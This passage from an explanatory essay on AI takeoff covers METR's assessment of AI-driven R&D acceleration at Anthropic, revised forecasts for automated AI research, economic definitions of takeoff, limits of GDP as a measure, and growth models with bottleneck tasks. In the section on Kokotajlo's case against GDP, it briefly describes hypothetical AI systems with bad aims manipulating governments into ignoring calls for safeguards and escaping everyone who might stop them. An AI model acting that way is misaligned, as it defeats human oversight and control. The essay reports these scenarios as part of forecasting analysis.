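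Much of the uncertainty comes from missing data. Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else in the model would remove only 24 percent. AI companies are much better placed than outsiders to measure the rate.

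### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got an unusually close look at one such company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

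METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence for this estimate comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

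Including models from every developer brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the change look bigger than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make Anthropic's own record a better guide to its progress.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could instead suggest that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

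AI progress can speed up without AI causing it. Epoch AI had earlier found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and people could have invented these without help from AI. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

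Readers cannot check the guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. The redactions covered details of bottlenecks, forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which are close to the data most needed for Tadepalli's model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this either. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

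The assessment doesn't show that the software feedback loop has started to run by itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Anthropic's stock of chips also wasn't fixed. A twofold speed-up under these conditions is compatible with r above 1 or, as in the earlier example of a weakening loop, below 1.

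The assessment also gives little basis for estimating how long takeoff will last by the capability measures. Bostrom's interval runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, and an index score doesn't show how far away human-level AI is or how far superintelligence lies beyond it. Davidson's measure requires the share of cognitive work that AI could readily do, which the benchmarks don't provide either. They cover tasks with clear answers, many of them nearly solved, while research also involves deciding what is worth trying. The strongest conclusion the public evidence supports is that progress on such tasks sped up at one leading company before AI could do the company's research alone.

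Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A company can cross it by observing or expecting overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying, in a securities filing from the same week, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

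### From a faster pace to faster researchers

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project concluded from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One can get roughly this number by splitting the doubling into two factors that multiply to 2. AI's 80 percent share is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15. Applying the same share to METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4.

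Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why, using a doubling as the example.

AI improves through larger training runs and better software. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double total progress to four units a year while training runs keep growing at their old pace, software would have to contribute three units, so it would have to improve three times as fast. If software had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

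Improving software takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software, which is a factor of four to nine. The faster pace also uses up good ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain it. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary factor may be about ten, though it could be substantially more or less. For a 1.7-fold speed-up instead of a doubling, the same steps give a factor of roughly four to six, before allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find.

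A tenfold gain in this sense is better than hiring ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. It is also a bigger gain than writing ten times as much code. If coding was half of a researcher's job and coding output rose eightfold, total output might rise less than threefold.

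Cotra found it striking that Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, close to the calculated ten, but such reports are fairly weak support for that figure. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research also asked how Anthropic had worded its question and how long people had spent answering it. A researcher who says "12 times" might mean the speed of coding, the value of the results, or how long the new work would have taken without AI. The last would be by far the largest if AI now makes it worthwhile to run analyses that nobody would have bothered with before.

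### The move to 2027

The size of the speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the most aggressive forecast in the group, with a 50 percent chance of SAR arriving before 2029. Even so, his version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had lengthened the group's forecasts for full coding automation by three to five years, largely because the group had come to expect a smaller AI speed-up to research before that point. METR's estimate suggests that the group was wrong to lower its expected speed-up.

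By 10 November, every contributor to the new forecast had moved to expecting SAR in 2027. They used several methods.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the exponential growth in researchers' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
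| Extend the growing research speed-up that comes with each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out the effect of further automation, which is one reason their dates might be too late. The full model includes it, but the earliest date in the table also depends on a model that had just failed to predict its main input. Discarding the runs that don't match the evidence is sound if the model is roughly right and only its settings were uncertain. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. The group looked for an explanation of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When it also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's forecast moved later.

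The methods are also less independent than they look. METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the new forecasts, and the automation figures also came from Anthropic. If AI's contribution is near the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up is about 1.2, and much of the case for moving SAR so sharply disappears.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 slightly under 50 percent. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the companies themselves had been describing the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

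To estimate how long the step from SAR to superintelligence will take, the group also needs a view on the feedback loop. One of its methods uses a simple model from Tom Davidson, in which the step takes about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens. In Tadepalli's simulations, such an explosion was about as likely as not.

### The sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder as it continues, and that better AI may be necessary to maintain the present pace. The feedback equation allows for this. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, software that doubles in quality every year needs about 59 percent more research effort each year to keep up that pace. AI could supply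 most of the extra effort without making progress any faster, so a steady pace doesn't show that AI is contributing little.

If Naam's measure of the loop's strength works like r, Naam's estimate of r is between 0.1 and 0.2, far below Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 and outside its 95 percent interval. They therefore disagree mostly about how much research effort each further software improvement will require, and both ask for better data.

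Naam published the essay in September, six weeks before METR's assessment. He argued partly that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. The assessment weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic, but his main claim can still hold because a loop with r well below 1 can double the pace of progress for a while. Continued acceleration would be harder for him to explain, particularly if Anthropic's supply of chips grew no faster than before.

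Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog Noahpinion, is agnostic about an explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without one. If Smith is right and no explosion occurs, a takeoff in Bostrom's sense could still happen through years of steady improvement.

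## Economic definitions: how fast output grows

Economic definitions of takeoff are based only on output, usually gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A software intelligence explosion could begin and end inside a few data centres before the output of food, housing or medicine increased.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known economic test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Without the requirement that the four years end first, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles normally lies inside a four-year period in which it also at least doubles.

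Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, because 1.19<sup>4</sup> is about 2. Doubling in one year takes 100 percent. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, and it has not grown by even 9.5 percent in any year since modern records began. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year during its long boom, doubling roughly every seven years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore mean far faster growth than the world has ever experienced.

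The label also misleads people about dates. On Christiano's view, AI transforms the economy before anyone builds the most powerful systems, so a slow takeoff can mean bigger changes sooner. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off.

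The test allows a third outcome, in which output never doubles in a single year. If growth rose to 19 percent a year and stayed there, output would double in four years, but there would be no one-year doubling for this to precede.

### Why weaker AI might show up in output first

Christiano argued that people would build very powerful AI before they built incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems would already be very valuable, so firms would use them widely, and these systems might raise growth to 50 percent a year before better ones raised it to 100 percent. Christiano expected years to pass between the two.

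Whether this produces a slow takeoff depends on how fast AI's contribution grows. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* takes the simplest case, in which AI can replace people perfectly and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, so total output roughly doubles in that period too. The table adds 3 percent annual growth in human output and compares a yearly tripling of AI output with a yearly fivefold rise.

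| Year | Growth if AI output triples yearly | Growth if AI output rises fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 11% | 4% |
| 3 | 24% | 9% |
| 4 | 53% | 29% |
| 5 | Just over 100% | Just over 100% |
| Total output after year 4, compared with the start | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

The tripling case is a slow takeoff and the fivefold case is a fast one, but somebody living through them might not notice much difference, because growth passes 10 percent only a year or two earlier in the slow case. The result depends on AI replacing people perfectly, which is a generous assumption.

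Eliezer Yudkowsky went through Christiano's argument line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat transcript. He accepted that weaker versions always come first but denied that they have proportionate effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, and that was of little practical use. Chimpanzees have most of humans' biological equipment, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

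Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI developers are trying to make AI useful and will find the intermediate steps, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to open up a huge range of new abilities. AI developers could come across a similar change before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

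He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from affecting the growth figures. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if trials and approval take nearly all the time. Yudkowsky forecast that growth would stay at about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Under Christiano's test, this would be a fast takeoff only if an AI dismantling the solar system counts as economic output, which Yudkowsky accepted for the sake of argument.

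Economic history offers few precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year period, and it shrank between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery. Estimates of output that far back are also very rough.

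Evidence from the current boom is mixed. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Imperfect AI is clearly selling, as Christiano expected. But most firms use it lightly or not at all, and its effect on overall productivity growth still appears small.

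### Thresholds, doubling times and levels

Other economic definitions set a growth rate without specifying the order of events. "Explosive growth" usually means growth of 30 percent a year or more. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which doesn't specify a growth rate. According to Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI that raises world output growth to about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

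The factor of ten fits the comparison with the industrial revolution. By common estimates, world output grew about 0.3 percent a year in the three centuries before 1820, and it now grows about ten times as fast. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to about 30 percent a year.

Cotra also had a version that doesn't require any growth to have happened. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes her as defining transformative AI by the tenfold acceleration it would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Like Davidson's tasks that AI "could readily automate", this definition describes what AI could do, so a laboratory could have transformative AI in this sense while the economy was still growing at 3 percent.

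One can convert any steady growth rate g into a doubling time with the formula ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Threshold | Growth a year | Doubling time | Size of economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the present world rate | 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times |
| Output twice as high in 15 years | 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| Output ten times as high in 15 years | 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years | 13 times |
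| Transformative AI, lower end | 20% | 3.8 years | 15 times |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times |
| Hanson's "every few months", taken as three | 1,500% | 3 months | A billion billion times |

The last figure is absurd, which is a reason to think that growth at Hanson's speed could only be brief. Some of the thresholds in the table are also close together. For example, a tenfold rise in output over 15 years requires growth only slightly slower than Christiano's four-year doubling.

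The level of output is often a better guide than its annual growth rate, because growth can be high when an economy is only recovering from a slump. If a war or pandemic cuts output by a fifth and it recovers the next year, growth in the recovery year is 25 percent, within Cotra's range. Even real explosive growth may add little to output if it is brief. One year at 30 percent, followed by a return to 3 percent, leaves the economy only 26 percent larger than it would have been. A forecasting question about the level of output in 15 years would avoid both problems, but it couldn't be resolved until then.

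### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo thinks planning should focus on the point of no return rather than on any threshold of economic growth. This is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change who or what controls the outcome, and he argues that it could easily come before growth speeds up.

Kokotajlo's first premise is that faster growth would be an effect of advances in AI. Nuclear fusion or asteroid mining might also raise growth, but probably not within the next twenty years. Growth should therefore rise some time after the AI that causes it exists. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting the use of fossil fuels from global temperatures. He applies this criticism both to people who extrapolate the long acceleration in world output and conclude that transformative AI is near, and to people who point to a century without further acceleration and conclude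 that it is far off.

The second premise is that AI would also cause a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after a different delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets of abilities will arrive together or that the delays are about equal, so one should expect the two events to happen at different times.

Kokotajlo then gives reasons why the point of no return might come before economic growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Speeding up the world economy requires designing and testing products and building factories, while power can be seized faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival states might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. An AI with bad aims might only need to persuade governments to keep ignoring the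 few people calling for more safeguards, which plenty of important people would probably already be telling them to do.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and their position would have been very hard to reverse. World output was still on roughly its ancient trend then, and its growth only really picked up around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the comparison is far from perfect, and he takes seriously Christiano's objection to it. But he only has to show that a huge shift in power can happen without much change in world growth, and the example does show this.

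Kokotajlo allows that growth might speed up first, or at about the same time, and claims only that GDP is "tenuously and noisily connected" to what people care about.

He also invents two futures in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer about speed. In the first, weaker AI is enormously profitable for years, everyone is alarmed, and many developers are close to the lead. But the products spread so slowly that growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between, so the takeoff counts as fast even though people had years of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and suddenly produces human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon gets past everyone who might have stopped it, but the takeoff counts as slow because the AI is so expensive that output takes four years to double.

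Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower to the extent that smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, AI systems differ from one another, people are worried about the risk, many projects are close to the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what he cares about, but some can suggest a slow takeoff while others suggest a fast one, and two people could disagree about all five even after the takeoff.

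In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett added evidence for the delay. He quoted a summary by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt of research on technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. Firms have to reorganise at some cost before they gain from these technologies, so output and productivity may fall at first. If AI follows this pattern, growth could be disappointing just as AI becomes powerful, and GDP would be a misleading guide to AI's power.

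Christiano was not convinced because, as Kokotajlo reports it, he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than past technologies. Companies could then deploy AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions arrived. This is the best defence of the economic test because it addresses the delay directly. But faster development also brings the better versions sooner, so the defence works only if deployment speeds up more than research does. Much of deployment is work such as construction and regulatory approval, which AI may not speed up.

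The test also has a more practical justification. Military power usually depends on making things in large quantities, so a country that gained it from AI might well show a surge in output. Statistical offices publish GDP, whereas much of the best evidence on AI research stays inside the companies.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP values most things at what buyers pay for them, so it largely misses free services. Someone who gets good legal advice from a free chatbot instead of a solicitor is better off, but measured output falls by the solicitor's fee. Statisticians try to adjust prices when products get better, but this is hard when a product had no close equivalent the year before. They can't easily say, for example, how many of last year's medical consultations equal one with a much better doctor.

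Even with perfect price data, measured output would not reflect some technological progress. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. If people keep buying the two halves in the same proportions, a basket that cost $100 now costs $55, so the same money buys 82 percent more. If the first half instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, so the same money buys about 100 percent more. The further thousandfold improvement adds only about a tenth to measured output, because nearly all spending now goes to the half that didn't improve.

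GDP can also make AI look more important than it is. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres. Building them counts as output as it happens, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for the AI they run.

A total can also hide large changes for particular groups. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2 percent a year. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1 percent a year. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the difference among young workers, and some attribute it to remote work.

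Some critics question the pursuit of GDP growth as well as its measurement. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that powerful AI is more dangerous when built in an economy devoted to growth. They also plot five published AI scenarios as paths for world GDP per person, including human extinction, which appears on such a chart only as a steep fall in that figure. They attribute the wide spread between the scenarios mainly to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists don't, and note that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models.

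### From Nordhaus's tests to the Stanford tracker

Since GDP may respond late, economists have looked for other measures that should change as growth takes off. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, firms can replace labour with capital fairly easily, and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant, because capital gradually replaces labour in production.

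That model makes several testable predictions. Productivity growth should rise, and the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise too, eventually towards 100 percent. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, a conclusion summarized in the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* as "not before 2100". Robin Hanson wrote in *Failed Singularity Model* that the best estimates for four of the six predictions had the opposite sign from the one predicted. Nordhaus's data came from before modern language models, so they could not rule out that those models would change the direction of the trends.

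The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns this approach into a regularly updated tracker of twelve US data series. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock. It dropped two because they are hard to measure, though it hopes to add one of them later, productivity gains missing from the official accounts. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because an AI boom could raise or lower it.

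The lab also added output growth, energy use and real interest rates. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they would see less reason to save. A more unusual measure the lab added traces each dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain to calculate how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. If the share going to capital reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making machines without any human labour.

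The lab grades each series by comparing it with what might have happened without a transformation. It fits a trend to past data, typically from 1997 to 2019, then simulates later values as if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The series counts as strong evidence of transformation if its latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations, and as mild evidence if the average is at or above the 80th but below the 95th. It counts as contradictory evidence if the average is at or below the 20th, and as neutral if it is between the 20th and the 80th.

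| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain); labour productivity growth; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |

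The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. It graded output growth and the two measures of productivity growth, the three series closest to what most people mean by economic takeoff, as neutral. The only change since the tracker's launch in June was that interest rates moved from neutral to mild. Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing.

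The two strong readings are weaker evidence than their grade suggests. Because the baseline goes flat in 2010, a series can score highly by continuing an old trend, and the lab describes both as long-running rises that have not stopped. Also, if all twelve series had stayed flat and moved independently, two or three would still have reached the mild or strong grades by chance. Six reached them, but several of those measure nearly the same thing, so the excess over chance is small.

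On 13 July, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for an economic transformation that could exceed the industrial revolution and happen much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, was one of the organisers. The tracker had shown nothing decisive twelve days earlier, but that is consistent with the call for urgency if one expects output to grow faster only late in the transformation. In that case, waiting for a clear signal in the growth figures would use up much of the time available to prepare.

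## Why large gains in AI ability may raise growth a little or a lot

How much AI raises economic growth depends mostly on how much of the economy's work people still have to do. Economists who expect a small effect and those who expect explosive growth often use nearly the same equations. They reach different answers because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how soon, and how much an abundance of some things can make up for a shortage of others.

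### Growth when machines can do the workers' jobs

Investment normally has diminishing returns. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only about a third, because there aren't enough people to run them all. Doubling the machines again costs twice as much and raises output by another third. Sustained growth therefore has to come from better technology.

Machines that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit. Doubling the machines would then double the workforce as well, so output would double, and some of the extra output could pay for more machines. The economy would grow at this rate:

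growth rate = s × B − d

Here s is the share of output that people invest, B is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. Korinek and colleagues put the US capital stock at 3.5 times a year's output, which makes B about 0.29, and they put d at 5 percent. If people invested a quarter of output, growth would be about 2 percent a year, no faster than now. Ending the shortage of workers therefore does little for growth by itself if machines take years to produce output worth their cost. If robots and chips did so in one year, growth would be 20 percent a year, and if they took six months, it would be 45 percent. Better technology keeps raising B, so growth can keep rising without a fixed limit.

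Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect growth about ten times faster if AI can broadly replace human labour. First, AI workers could multiply rapidly, and second, automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a jump in output. Third, the economy has increasing returns. Any number of workers can use the same idea, so an economy that doubles its machines, workers and researchers more than doubles its output. This doesn't make growth accelerate in rich countries because people don't have more children as they get richer, but an economy can turn extra output directly into more AI workers. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

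Moll and Imas agree that growth theory allows for explosive growth. They say a standard undergraduate model can produce it with numbers that look reasonable, but they object to the assumptions behind those numbers.

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, turns the argument into year-by-year forecasts of variables including automation, world output, investment and wages. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call it an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics. In GATE, spending on chips and AI software determines effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more chips let more copies of it work at once. Output rises, and investors decide how much of it to spend on more AI. Potlogea and Ho found that growth surged more easily than expected, and that AI could justify far more investment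 than it was getting.

The dates GATE forecasts depend heavily on how much effective compute full automation would take, which nobody knows. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 100 makes the forecast two years too early. If it grows threefold a year, the same mistake makes the forecast about four years too early. The size of the growth surge depends more on how well automated tasks can substitute for tasks that aren't automated, and on how much it costs to build factories and data centres quickly. GATE also assumes that investors foresee what AI will be worth and plan for it, whereas real investors may become too nervous to invest.

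### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that AI hasn't automated and that limits the output of everything that depends on it. An airport with free, unlimited air traffic control can still handle only as many flights as its runways allow.

Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, and let y be the amount of each that gets done. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes. Above one, the economy can manage without some of them altogether. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and at that value total output Y follows a simple rule:

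1/Y = the average of 1/y over all tasks

If y is 1 for every task, Y is also 1. If AI then makes output unlimited on a share f of the tasks, 1/y falls to zero for those tasks and the average of 1/y across all tasks falls to 1 − f. Total output is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 − f) if people stay on their old tasks. If the people whose tasks AI took over instead spread evenly across the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as many workers, and total output is multiplied by 1/(1 − f)<sup>2</sup>.

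| Share of tasks automated | Output if people stay on their old tasks | Yearly growth over 15 years | Output if freed workers move | Yearly growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5% | 1.6 times | 3.0% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times | 35.9% |

So AI could do half of everything people now do, free and in any quantity, and still add less than five percentage points a year to growth over 15 years. Automating a single industry would add much less. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. In the model above, free and unlimited software would raise output by a one-time 2 percent, or 4 percent if every programmer found other work.

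Output depends heavily on whether people move to other kinds of work, and many don't move easily. Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. In US data from 2010 to 2019, only 19 percent of jobseekers from cognitive occupations who found work took jobs outside those occupations. Among managers and professionals, the figure was about 10 percent. Output after sudden automation would therefore start closer to the table's lower figures and rise towards the higher ones as people retrained.

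The elasticity makes as much difference. If half of tasks are automated and no workers change tasks, output can rise by at most 26 percent with an elasticity of 0.25, and at most sixteenfold with an elasticity of 0.8. With an elasticity of one or more, output can rise without limit. Published estimates fall on both sides of one, so the evidence does not firmly establish that bottlenecks exist across the whole economy, though most of these modellers think they do. Tadepalli uses the same formula to calculate ceilings on AI research, with workers changing tasks and an elasticity of 0.61.

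Bottlenecks limit the total gain, but growth can still be very fast before that limit is reached. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* finds that partial automation could produce double-digit growth for decades, even though the slowest-improving task determines growth in the long run. The table supports this for high levels of automation. A hundredfold gain is enough for 48 years of growth at 10 percent, a tenfold gain for 24 years, and a twofold gain for only seven. Two people who agree about bottlenecks can therefore forecast very different growth over the coming decades if one expects AI to stop at half of all tasks and the other at nine-tenths.

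### Weak links in the past and future

Economists also call bottleneck tasks "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links have held back American growth since 1950. A firm replaces a worker when a machine becomes just as cheap, so it saves almost nothing at first. It gains later because the machine improves faster than a person would. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Over 20 years, a three-point gap raises a machine's productivity relative to a worker's by about 80 percent.

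When machines improve only at the tasks they already do, the tasks that people still do soon limit growth. Productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 came mainly from extending automation to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual pace, total factor productivity growth over the period would have been 87 percent lower.

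They then project this process forward, in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, which means that the equations no longer describe an economy. Even in this extreme case, the explosion takes more than three decades and comes only when AI has automated the last weak links.

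The historical estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". In their January draft, they put the gap between machines and people at five percentage points or more a year, and calculated that faster growth would make output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060. They warned then that the numbers would probably change.

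*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* raises two more basic objections. Jones and Tonetti's model allows people or machines to do a task but has no separate category for AI that works like an employee and grows in number with investment. Adding one could remove the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour. The model also treats people and machines as substitutes within each task. If they work together on a bottleneck task, as a nurse might with an AI that handles diagnosis, better machines ease the bottleneck before anyone automates the task.

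*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but disputes when robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. It forecasts that this will happen by about the end of this decade, while Jones's slower projection implies the 2040s or later. According to the essay, this difference probably accounts for nearly all the disagreement about growth. If so, much of the argument about the economy depends on when robots will reach this level, which economists have no special ability to predict.

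### Anthropic's three scenarios

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which Korinek and colleagues work out what different assumptions would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
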